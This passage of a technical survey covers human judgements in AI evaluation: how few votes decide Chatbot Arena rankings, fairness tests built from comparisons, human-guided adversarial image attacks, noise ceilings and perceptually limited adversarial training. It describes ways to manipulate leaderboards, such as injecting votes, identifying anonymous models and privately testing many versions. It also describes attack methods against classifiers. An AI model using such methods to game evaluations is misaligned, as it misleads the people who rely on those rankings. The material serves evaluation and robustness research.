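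1. It fits scores to all the votes and finds the closest pairs of models on either side of the cut-off, for example first and second place.
2. For each vote, it estimates how much the gap between the two models would change without that vote.
3. It removes the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead, up to a fixed share of the total.
4. It fits the scores again without those votes and checks whether the order has really changed.

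The last step rules out false alarms, though the program can miss a small set of votes that would have changed the order. The most influential votes tend to be surprising. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 80% of the time, losing to that opponent lowers its score more than losing to an equal does.

In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed which model ranked first. GPT-4-0125-preview had been first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. The two removed votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to the models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it moved into first place. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

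| Data | Judges | Votes or matches removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
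| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the first two models were practically tied. If a model has 5,000 votes, removing one surprising loss raises its score by roughly 0.14 points, while its interval is about ±10 points. Removing two votes can therefore reverse only a gap that is too small to rely on. Random removals had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other data set, the top model stayed first in all 100.

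Ranks based on intervals were somewhat more stable, but 29 votes were still enough to change which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. These ranks depend on whether two models' intervals overlap, and some model will often be so close to that threshold that a small change in the votes can alter its rank. The intervals also assume that votes are independent draws, which isn't quite true if the same person votes many times.

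MT-bench was the only language-model test that held up when the program removed 1% of the votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges made it more robust. Given the sports data, explanations of this kind are hard to accept without further evidence.

The size of the gap between first and second place matters in every case. Basketball results don't depend on anyone's taste, but 17 of almost 110,000 games decided first place. The tennis results were robust without any expert judges. MT-bench compared only six models, which may have been further apart.

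Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't distinguish between models, and checking the quality of votes. They found no consistent difference in robustness between human and AI judges.

### Adding votes and selecting entries

People can also promote a model by adding votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. A rough calculation for the November table gives a similar number. Gemini 4 Argon would need about 550 extra wins against models of similar strength to gain the 7 points that separated it from first place. Gemini 4 Neon, which had far fewer votes, would need only about 110 to gain as much, so new models are the easiest to push up.

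Hiding the models' names gives limited protection against vote manipulation. Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote a response, and can then vote for or against that model every time it appears. Three of the researchers, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Stoica, had worked on the original Chatbot Arena paper, so the study is partly a response from the arena's own team. Huang and colleagues propose requiring users to log in, limiting how often they can vote and detecting malicious votes. These measures make an attack harder, but a patient group with many accounts could still look like ordinary users.

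Careless voting can also change how models rank. When Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two models shifted by up to five places.

Developers can gain an advantage without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes private testing that let large companies try several versions of a model on Arena and report only the best. If a company tests ten equally good versions with 4,262 votes each, chance alone will put the highest-scoring one about 8 points above its true score, which is more than the gap between first and second place in November. New votes after release would remove this error, but not any advantage from choosing the version that best suits the taste of Arena's voters.

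### Testing a classifier on compared items

Comparisons can also test a classifier if it computes a score as well as a category. Suppose a program scores four comments for toxicity, giving P 0.9, Q 0.6, R 0.4 and S 0.2. People compare four pairs of these comments, without having to decide whether any single comment counts as toxic. They judge P worse than Q, R worse than Q, R worse than S and P worse than S. The program's scores agree with three of the four judgments, so its pairwise accuracy is 75%.

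If items have two class labels and the test uses every pair with one item from each class, pairwise accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, a standard measure of how well scores separate two classes. However, pairwise accuracy does not depend on the cut-off. A filter that removes comments scoring above 0.1 would remove all four comments here, and one with a cut-off of 0.95 would remove none, but both have the same pairwise accuracy. Developers therefore still need some labels near the cut-off to check what the filter does.

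### Comparative separation

*Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to test whether a classifier treats two groups equally. It starts from a fairness criterion called separation, which requires that among people with the same true label, the classifier's output does not depend on their group. In a yes-or-no credit decision, for example, good applicants must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must bad applicants.

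Comparative separation replaces the true labels with comparisons. When people rank one applicant above another, the classifier must be equally likely to rank them in the same order, whichever groups they come from. This gives four combinations to check, because the higher-ranked and lower-ranked applicants can each come from either group.

For yes-or-no classifiers, Xi and colleagues prove that the two criteria are equivalent. Such a classifier puts a good applicant above a bad one only if it accepts the first and rejects the second. If T is the share of good applicants from a group that it accepts, and N the share of bad applicants that it rejects, then

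$$P(\text{correct order} \mid \text{better from } a,\ \text{worse from } b) = T_a \times N_b$$

If this product is the same for all four combinations, T and N must each be equal across the two groups, unless the classifier rejects every good applicant or accepts every bad one. If it rejects every good applicant, for example, all four products are zero even if it rejects more bad applicants from one group than from the other. In one of the paper's simulations, the classifier accepted 80% of good applicants from both groups, but rejected 64% of bad applicants from one group and 56% from the other. It therefore got 51% of pairs in the right order when the worse applicant came from the first group, and 45% when the worse applicant came from the second.

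Detecting such a difference takes more comparisons than labels. When good and bad applicants are equally common, half of all random pairs contain two applicants of the same kind, and these pairs provide no usable order. Xi and colleagues calculate that a test needs about two comparisons to replace each label. In the simulation above, 1,000 labels revealed the unfairness 48% of the time, and 2,000 comparisons revealed it 50% of the time. With a fair classifier, each test raised a false alarm about 10% of the time.

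At that rate, comparisons save time only if each takes less than half as long as a label. Few of the timing studies above found savings that large, though they timed comparisons against ratings rather than yes-or-no labels. Choosing pairs that the classifier scores far apart would waste fewer questions, but it would bias the test because the choice would depend on the output being tested.

Xi and colleagues then used two common fairness data sets. COMPAS covers 7,214 criminal defendants and whether they reoffended within two years, and German Credit covers 1,000 applicants. They trained simple classifiers, with and without corrections for bias, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Without a correction, both tests found unfairness by sex and race on COMPAS in every run. Results differed more on German Credit, where, after one correction, the label test found unfairness by sex in 13.5%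 of runs and the comparison test in 35%. One possible reason is that the comparison test treats pairs as independent, although each applicant appeared in about four of them.

The researchers derived the comparisons in these experiments from existing labels instead of asking people to make them. The results therefore show that the arithmetic works, but not that people would answer more reliably or quickly. Xi and colleagues list a study with human judges as future work.

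### When a comparison adds something

Comparisons suit properties that come in degrees, such as the toxicity of a comment or the severity of a disease on a scan. Two people may disagree about where "toxic" begins and still agree on which of two comments is worse. Nearly every pair of items can be ranked on such a property, so Xi and colleagues expect that one comparison could replace one label.

But their proof doesn't cover graded properties. They tried the test on 284 software tasks that developers had graded by effort, comparing a network trained normally with one trained to reduce bias. An existing measure of unfairness was 0.011 for the first network and 0.006 for the second, while the comparison test found a violation in 33% and 31% of runs. Either there was little bias to remove, or the two criteria differ when a property has more than two levels. The theory is therefore strongest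 for yes-or-no labels, where comparisons are least useful.

For a plain category, a comparison often has no sensible answer. Xi and colleagues give the example of asking which of two dog photographs looks more like a dog. People might pick the more typical breed, but a classifier that scores the other photograph higher has made no mistake if it calls both dogs. If one photograph shows a dog and the other a cat, the question has an answer, but two class labels would provide the same information and also show whether the classifier got each photograph right. Categories such as horse, deer and ship have no single scale on which to compare the pictures.

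## Testing classifiers under attack with human judgements

An altered photograph has an original to compare it with, unlike two unrelated photographs of dogs. People can say which of several altered copies is closest to the original, whether they notice any change in a copy, and whether it still shows the same thing.

### A person inside the search

Salamati and colleagues used judgements of closeness to find adversarial examples. Their attacker can send images to a classifier and see the labels it outputs, but knows nothing about its parameters or probabilities. The attack uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a method that improves a population of candidates over several rounds. In each round, the program does the following:

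1. It draws L altered images at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. It selects the K best of them.
3. It moves the centre of the distribution towards those K images and adjusts how widely, and in which directions, the next candidates will vary.

The best images would normally be those that fool the classifier with the smallest Lp norm. But the program needs only the K best images, not their norms, so a person can select them. The program blacks out every candidate that the classifier still gives the same label as the original. From the rest, the person picks the K images that look closest to the original.

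How much the person has to do depends on how many numbers the search has to set. In one version, the attack could only darken the red, green and blue of the whole image, which takes three numbers, and three rounds of picking 5 images from 20 were enough. When the attack could change every pixel separately, the person did 100 or 180 rounds of picking 2 images from 4.

With the usual settings, the new centre m is a weighted average of the selected images:

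$$m \leftarrow \sum_{s=1}^{K} w_s\, x_s, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_K > 0, \qquad \sum_{s=1}^{K} w_s = 1$$

where x₁ is the best image, x₂ the second best, and so on. Salamati and colleagues write that only the choice of the K images matters, not their order. Their formula contradicts this unless all the weights are equal. Hansen's tutorial, *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), suggests weights that fall in equal steps as a simple setting. For five images, these are 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%, so the best image counts five times as much as the fifth. A program that applied them to an unordered choice would have to invent an order.

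With weights of 1/K, the new centre is the average of the selected images, so they don't need to be ranked. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026), a software framework, offers equal weights as an alternative to its default weights, which give lower-ranked candidates less weight. Some versions of the method also use the rejected candidates to adjust the spread, and those candidates must also have equal weights.

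Salamati and colleagues thought that the images people selected looked better than those selected using the L1 norm, the sum of all pixel changes. They could have tested this impression by asking new judges which of the two images was closer to the original, without telling them how either was made.

### How far people agree on the closest images

If each person picked different images, the result of the search would depend on who picked them. Salamati and colleagues therefore showed 20 students and researchers the last round of candidates for ten traffic signs and small photographs. Each participant picked the five images closest to the original. On average, a participant's picks differed from the group's average choice by 0.73 of the five, while the L1 norm's picks differed by 1.18.

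If p is the share of participants who picked an image, the individual figure equals the sum of p(1 − p) over all the images. After a small correction for comparing people with themselves, this is the average number of picks on which two participants differ, about 0.77. Two participants therefore shared about 4.2 of their five picks on average, while the norm shared about 3.8 with a typical participant.

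The norm was thus a slightly worse guide to one person's choice than another person's choice was, by 0.4 of a pick. With only ten images and no error bars, that gap could be partly due to chance. It is also unclear how impressive the agreement is, because participants saw only the candidates that fooled the classifier, and the paper gives only the maximum number of these, 20. Two people choosing at random would differ in 3.75 picks if they saw 20 candidates, but in only 1.43 if they saw seven.

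### An attack on robustly trained networks

Salamati and colleagues also attacked handwritten-digit networks trained to keep the label constant when the image changes by at most ε in the L∞ norm. They compared their search with the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

| Limit ε in training | Success of single-step attack | Success of CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 46.7% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 46.7% |
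| 0.10 | 10% | 73.3% |
| 0.15 | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.20 | 36.7% | 83.3% |

All these percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each network was tested on 30 digits. With so few digits, an observed success rate of 46.7% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 64%. The single-step attack is also a weak baseline.

A bigger problem is that the single-step attack had to stay within ε, while CMA-ES had no such limit. In another experiment with the same search settings, on networks without robust training, the largest pixel change averaged more than half of the brightness range, though a refinement step reduced it. The search therefore probably went well beyond the limits in the table. If so, it found recognisable digits outside the region that the training covered, and didn't break the robustness that the training was meant to provide.

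It is also doubtful that people guided this search. The program kept 120 of 240 candidates in each round, and nobody is likely to pick the closest 120 images with any care. Salamati and colleagues used the same numbers in experiments where they selected candidates by a norm. They describe the attack as having perception in the loop, but they write that they counted an image as adversarial if human eyes could classify it correctly. People may have checked only the final images. Such a check is a useful human judgement, but it gives a class label rather than a top-K choice.

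### What people notice and what a norm measures

If an Lp norm measured visibility, every change that people can only just notice in a given photograph would have the same norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested this prediction. Participants pressed a key to strengthen an alteration to a photograph step by step, until the picture looked just noticeably different. The study used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, with ten kinds of alteration for each. Two came from standard attacks, and the others changed chosen pixels, such as a square in the middle or scattered dots.

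The prediction failed by a wide margin. With brightness measured from 0 to 255, the median L1 norm at which people noticed a change to the panda was about 1,070,000 for a single-step attack and about 8,900 for 96 scattered dots. The prediction also failed for the L∞ norm. For the cat, people noticed a change to a small rectangle when each value had moved by 35, and a change to a larger square when each had moved by 12.

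One comparison rules out all the Lp norms together. If an alteration changes s values by the same amount a, its norm is

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{s} a^p\right)^{1/p} = a\, s^{1/p}$$

Two alterations with the same s should then become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either at random positions or around the eyes. The median threshold was 62 at random positions but only 37 around the eyes. People look at eyes, and no pixel norm depends on where a change is.

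A change can be harder to see when it covers more of the image. In the panda photograph, people noticed a change to a central square at an average strength of 6.5, but noticed the same kind of change to the whole image only at 9.9. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edges made the change easier to notice.

The L3 norm varied least across the just noticeable images, though it still varied a lot. SSIM and distances between a classifier's features also failed to match human judgements. For the macaw, the median feature distance at the threshold was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for an attack with many steps. The difference is unsurprising, because the attack is designed to change the network's features as much as possible. Sen and colleagues did not test a distance fitted to human comparisons.

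Only 42 of the 68 participants passed all the attention checks, and three photographs can't represent all images. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to reject the claim that some norm always matches perception. The study doesn't show how badly a norm performs on typical attacks, and it covers only how visible the changes to an image are, not whether they change its class.

### Relabelling successful attacks

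People have to relabel an altered picture to find out whether the alteration has changed what it shows. Bartoldson and colleagues had people relabel the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best CIFAR-10 network got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid. In 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most of the human judges gave the same wrong label as the network. For example, both labelled an attacked horse as a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

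The true class appears to have changed in about 11% of the successful attacks, and another 17% no longer had a clear answer.

The three human judges labelled each attacked image before they saw its original, so the original could not influence them. Labelling the originals as well was a valuable control, because some CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to recognise even without an attack. On average, the judges labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, which was about 25% lower than on the originals. Each judge did at least 21% worse on the attacked images.

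Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two judges from a panel of four that included GPT-4 gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. They also estimated that people would score 90.46% on the full test, assuming people would recognise every attacked image that the network got right.

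That assumption is untested, and relabelling only the network's errors can raise its score but not lower it. It misses images where the network keeps the old label although the true class has changed, which Tramèr and colleagues found on handwritten digits. A fair recount would therefore also relabel a sample of the images counted as correct.

The *Human Perception Robustness Quiz* lets the public label 25 of these images, again with the attacked version first. It gives clear rules for borderline objects, such as counting a moose as a deer. But it tells visitors beforehand that such changes trick people and shows them a horse that has become a dog, so they may expect a trick and answer differently.

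### Images on which two classifiers disagree

People don't have to guide the search themselves. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, bring them in only after it has finished. The program looks for an image on which two classifiers confidently disagree. For classifiers that choose one class per image, a simple score for such an image is

$$\min\{P_1(a \mid x),\ P_2(b \mid x)\}$$

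where P₁(a | x) is the probability that classifier 1 gives to class a, and P₂(b | x) is the probability that classifier 2 gives to class b. If classifier 1 is 90% sure that the image shows a 7 and classifier 2 is 80% sure that it shows a 3, the score is 0.8.

The search doesn't require knowing the right answer or assuming that small changes preserve it. People can't agree with both classifiers afterwards, so any answer they give shows that at least one is wrong. If people see a 7, classifier 2 is wrong, and if they see nothing, both are wrong. The method can't reveal errors that the two classifiers share.

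Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits using answers from 30 people, and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers using answers from 60. People rated how likely each class was to be present, so they could also report that they saw nothing. The classifiers that best predicted these ratings learn what images of each class look like, rather than only how to tell the classes apart. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the networks with ordinary training. No classifier predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did.

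Many of the images looked like noise, particularly when neither classifier had robust training. A confident label for noise is an error, but it doesn't show where a classifier's boundary between horses and deer lies, so later researchers needed images that people could recognise.

### Robust ImageNet classifiers in 2026

The November 2026 study *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, whose authors include Golan, used an image generator to solve this problem. The generator, BigGAN, turns 128 numbers and a mixture of classes into a picture. CMA-ES searched for inputs that made two classifiers disagree, with 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. Salamati and colleagues had used the same method with people choosing the candidates, but here the program calculated which were best by minimising

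$$-\log P_1(a \mid x) - \log P_2(b \mid x)$$

The researchers used four robust classifiers, which form six pairs. They took all 56 ordered pairs from eight ImageNet classes, including frog, lion and race car. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of classes, they kept the three most controversial images, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

Sixty people each judged 168 images, so that every image had ten judges. They saw each image with two labels, one from each classifier, and chose the label that fitted better. They also said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit and didn't know where the labels came from.

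The table shows how often each classifier matched an individual answer on the images made with it.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy on ImageNet | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| Average | 53.6% | 50.0% |

By contrast, the majority of the other nine judges predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The design forces the four classifiers' figures to average about 50% whatever people answer, so that average doesn't show that the classifiers are no better than coin tosses. If one classifier outputs "frog" and the other "lion", a person who chooses "frog" agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Every answer therefore adds one agreement and one disagreement, and the four figures count equally in the average because each classifier took part in half of the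 images.

A single classifier could still have done well. When the researchers simulated people whose answers followed one classifier's preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement, that classifier reached 85% to 88%. But the other three would then have averaged only about 38%. Four classifiers can't all do well on this test, even if they all agree with people about nearly every ordinary photograph. The test shows that none of these four was clearly closer to people than the others.

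By the same arithmetic, the four classifiers had to average about 50% on the images on which all ten people agreed, and their individual scores were between 45% and 55%. A more detailed measure that also uses confidence does not have this constraint. It showed weak agreement for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and no reliable agreement for the other two.

### Seventeen independent classifiers

The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers. The researchers tested them on the same images but did not use them to make the images, so nothing in the design prevented them from agreeing with people. On average, they matched an individual person's answer 67.3% of the time, and the best reached 73.2%. Two people who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. The gap of 14 percentage points between the classifiers' average and the agreement between people has a 95% interval from 11.9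 to 16.0, so chance does not explain it.

Among these 17 classifiers, the study found no reliable correlation between agreement and robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or size, though a sample of 17 is too small to rule out a moderate one.

The images still put classifiers at a disadvantage. The search was for pictures that at least one robust classifier gets wrong, and classifiers with similar training often share errors. Nobody ran a similar search for pictures that people disagree about. The 14-point gap therefore applies to these unusual pictures and could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

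All 21 classifiers in the study had robust training, so the study can't show whether such training brings classifiers closer to people. The CIFAR-10 results of Golan and colleagues suggest that it does. The two findings are compatible, because a classifier can be closer to people than its predecessors and still be far from matching them.

The question also offers only two labels, so a person who sees a vague shape with wheels must choose between "race car" and "garbage truck". High agreement then shows only which label people think fits better, not that they would have named either class themselves. A third option, "neither", would separate these cases.

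### Human noise ceilings

If people disagree about an image, no classifier can match all of their answers. The noise ceiling is the highest score that any classifier could reach with one fixed output per image. If 80% of people would call an image a frog, a classifier that outputs "frog" matches 80% of answers, and no other output does better.

Researchers have only a sample of judges, so they estimate a lower and an upper bound on the ceiling. For the lower bound, they predict each person's answer from the majority of the other judges of that image. This is usually too low, because a small group may have the wrong majority. For the upper bound, they include the person's own answer in the majority. This is too high, because each answer then helps predict itself. On the 1,008 images in the 2026 study, the bounds were 85.9% and 88.1%.

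If, for each image, 80% of all people would choose the same one of two labels, the true ceiling is 80%. The following figures show how the bounds depend on the number of judges in this case.

| Judges per image | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 84% |
| 5 | 74% | 81% |
| 10 | 79% | 80% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% |

With three judges, a classifier at 75% could exceed the lower bound and still be five points short of the true ceiling. Ten judges are enough for most purposes.

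The ceiling is higher than the agreement between two people, which would be 68% in this example (0.8² + 0.2²), because a majority cancels out some individual errors. A classifier that matches 75% of answers would agree with people more often than a random person does, but less often than the majority answer does. Researchers should say which of these two benchmarks they mean by "human level". The 17 robust classifiers fell short of both.

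For ratings, Golan and colleagues applied the same idea using correlations. The lower bound was the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The upper bound was the highest average correlation that any single set of predictions could reach.

### A test protocol

These studies asked people different questions, and the answers support different claims. A tester should therefore decide on the claim before collecting any answers.

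| Claim | Question for judges | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The altered image still shows its original class | What does this show? (all classes, plus "unclear") | The majority's label |
| People can't spot the alteration | Does this image look real or modified? | The difference in ratings between altered and real images |
| Attack A stays closer to the original than attack B | Which of these two is closer to the original? | How often people choose each attack |
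| Classifier 1 matches people better than classifier 2 | Which label fits: the first, the second or neither? | Agreement with people, next to the noise ceiling |

Only the first question can correct a robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 attacked photographs right and 400 wrong. People relabel the 400 and find that 40 now clearly show the class the classifier gave, and 60 are unclear. They also relabel 200 of the 600 and find that 20 clearly show a new class, which suggests that about 60 of the 600 do. The classifier then has 600 − 60 + 40 = 580 right by people's labels, out of the 940 images that remain without the unclear ones, or 62%. If the tester had relabelled only the errors and dropped the 100 whose original labels no longer fitted, the result would have been 600 out of 900, or 67%.

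The number of judges needed per image depends on how the answers will be used. If 80% of people would choose the correct label from two options, a majority vote of three judges is wrong for 10% of images, and a majority vote of nine is wrong for 2%. Relabelling individual images therefore needs nine or ten judges, at least when the first few disagree.

To estimate an average score, adding images helps more than adding judges per image. Suppose a classifier matches 67% of answers and 87% of people agree on each image, roughly as in the 2026 study. With about 10,000 answers, ten judges for each of 1,008 images give a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points. Three judges for each of 3,360 images give about ±1.3 points, if differences between judges are small. A good compromise is to use three judges for most images and ten for a random sample of a few hundred, and to estimate the ceiling from that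 sample.

*SCOOTER* provides a detailed procedure for measuring how visible an attack's changes are to people. Each judge rates 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without being shown which original each altered image came from. In simulations based on its first three experiments, about 50 judges per attack gave stable averages.

An attack passes only if the average ratings of real and altered images demonstrably differ by less than 0.2 points. This is stricter than requiring no significant difference, which a small study could fail to find just because it is imprecise. If the measured difference is 0.1 and the margin of error is 0.15, the true difference could be 0.25, so the attack doesn't pass. None of the six attacks the researchers tested passed.

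Careless judges lower the ceiling and can make an attack look harder to see than it is. *SCOOTER* therefore tests colour vision and understanding of the task first, then mixes six attention checks into the main part. For the first three attacks, 196 of the 322 people invited gave usable answers, so a tester should invite about 1.6 people for every judge needed. Prior information also affects judgements, so judges who are labelling images should see an altered image before its original, and the instructions shouldn't give examples of successful attacks.

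An AI model can screen images before people see them, but older models were not reliable enough to replace human judges. GPT-4o consistently flagged altered images from only four of *SCOOTER*'s six attacks, although people noticed all six. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues relabelled, while the human judges averaged 64%. Newer models may do better, but a tester would have to check them against human judgements on a sample of the same images.

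## Training classifiers to resist attack with human comparisons

People can judge a few thousand attacked images for a test, but training produces far more. Suppose a program trains on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, passing over them 100 times and taking ten attack steps on each photograph in each pass. It would produce 50 million altered images. At three seconds per image, one person would need about 42,000 hours to judge them all, or some 20 years of full-time work.

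Researchers therefore use human judgements indirectly in training, to set or check the limit on attacks, to reshape the features a network computes, or to replace its class labels.

### Limiting attacks by a perceptual distance

Adversarial training usually looks for the worst alteration within an Lp norm, and the resulting network often fails against other kinds of alteration. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi replace the norm with the perceptual distance LPIPS. They call the method perceptual adversarial training (PAT). It looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

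$$\text{average over } (x,y) \text{ of } \max_{d(x,\,x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)$$

where d is the LPIPS distance between a photograph x and its altered copy x′. Small shifts and changes of colour can have a large Lp norm but a small LPIPS distance, so a single limit can cover many kinds of alteration.

Laidlaw and colleagues used human comparisons only to check PAT's distance, not to fit it. One version of LPIPS has weights fitted to people's answers, but PAT uses the version without them, which needs no human data.

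It is also harder to find the worst alteration within an LPIPS limit. If an attack goes beyond an L∞ limit, the program can simply move each pixel back into range. LPIPS depends on many network features at once, so PAT's attack subtracts a penalty instead, and maximises

$$L(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero within the limit and grows with the excess. The program raises λ from about 1 to 10 over ten steps, so the penalty for exceeding the limit by 0.1 rises from about 0.1 to 1. The program attacks only photographs that the network already classifies correctly, which saves time and keeps accuracy on unaltered photographs higher.

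To check whether LPIPS reflects what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers a photograph and an altered copy for one second each, with a short blank in between. The workers said whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. When the pictures were identical, workers answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed it. Because this correlation is between averages, LPIPS may still be inaccurate for a particular image. Two of the attacks had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, but people noticed the alterations 9% of the time with one and 27% of the time with the other, which was also the stronger attack. The stronger attack may have used more of the allowed distance, or it may have found changes that people see but that have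 a small LPIPS distance.

### How PAT does on attacks it has not seen

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The spatial attack shifts parts of the picture slightly, and the JPEG attack changes its compressed form. "All five" is the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly under all five attacks in the columns before it. In the last column, the attack is limited by LPIPS distance, computed with the network AlexNet.

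| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
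| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

PAT did not train on any of the five attacks, yet its best network resisted all of them on 32.5% of photographs, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative. Most of this gain came from the spatial and recolouring attacks. PAT does train against attacks within an LPIPS limit, but a stronger attack of that kind still fooled both networks on nearly every photograph (last column).

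Part of PAT's advantage may come from training on larger alterations. The penalty doesn't strictly enforce the limit, so the training attack sometimes exceeds it. When Laidlaw and colleagues brought every altered image back within the limit in a CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of photographs that the network classified correctly under every test attack fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 had a similar effect. PAT reached up to 65% accuracy against spatial attacks, but a network trained on spatial attacks at double the usual strength reached 76%. A fair comparison between PAT and other training would therefore need to use training attacks that are equally visible to people.

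### Later tests of PAT

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) disputes that PAT protects against new attacks in general, and concludes that it is unclear whether perceptual distances make training generalise better. On ImageNet-100, an attack limited in L1 norm reduced both a PAT network and an L2-trained network to 0% accuracy. The limit allowed an average change of about 0.8% of the brightness range per pixel value. The alterations used in PAT training had patterns similar to those of L2 attacks, which could explain why PAT did not help here.

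*R-LPIPS* (2023) limited the attack with an adversarially trained version of LPIPS instead of LPIPS itself. On CIFAR-10, a PAT network that resisted LPIPS-limited attacks fairly well was highly vulnerable to the R-LPIPS-limited ones. However, the two distances are on different scales, so the new attacks may have made larger changes to the images.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, including attacks with an LPIPS limit, at 20 strengths each. The defences had improved on average, but every network did worse than random guessing under its worst attack.

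Dai and colleagues also divide a network's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy any network reaches under that attack. In the ImageNet-100 experiment, the best network under each attack had usually been trained on it. The ratio there averages about 77% for PAT's best network, with a low of 65%, and about 68% for the L2-trained network, with a low of 35%. PAT therefore works well across moderate attacks of these five kinds, but it is not a general defence.

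Even with a better perceptual distance, limiting training to images that look unchanged would leave out visible alterations that preserve the class. For example, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs behind geometric masks with more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several networks fell sharply. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) addresses this problem with a measure meant to separate alterations that preserve the class from those that don't. The measure uses labelled images rather than human judgements of similarity.

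### Reshaping features with odd-one-out judgements

Human judgements can also change how a network represents images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks capture similarity well among close relatives, such as dog breeds, but poorly across broad categories. People group lizards with other animals, but one network placed them near some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

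Their method, AligNet, starts with THINGS, a dataset of odd-one-out judgements about photographs of objects. It has far too few judgements to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers use them to build a teacher that can answer many more questions:

1. They take a large vision network and fit a linear transformation of its features, so that its odd-one-out choices match people's, including how uncertain people are.
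2. The teacher processes the photographs in ImageNet, and a program groups them into clusters of similar images.
3. The program draws sets of three photographs, usually two from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gives each photograph a probability of being the odd one out.
4. A student network then trains to give the same probabilities.

For each set of three, the student's loss is the KL divergence

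$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the teacher gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and the student gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the loss is 0.34.

The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices on new THINGS questions, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7%. To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements, called Levels. On its questions about broad categories, the students' accuracy rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. That exceeds the 62% agreement between people, but the students had an easier target because they were compared with the majority answer.

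The students also improved on ordinary tasks. Given one labelled example per class, they classified images more accurately in 32 of 40 tests. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

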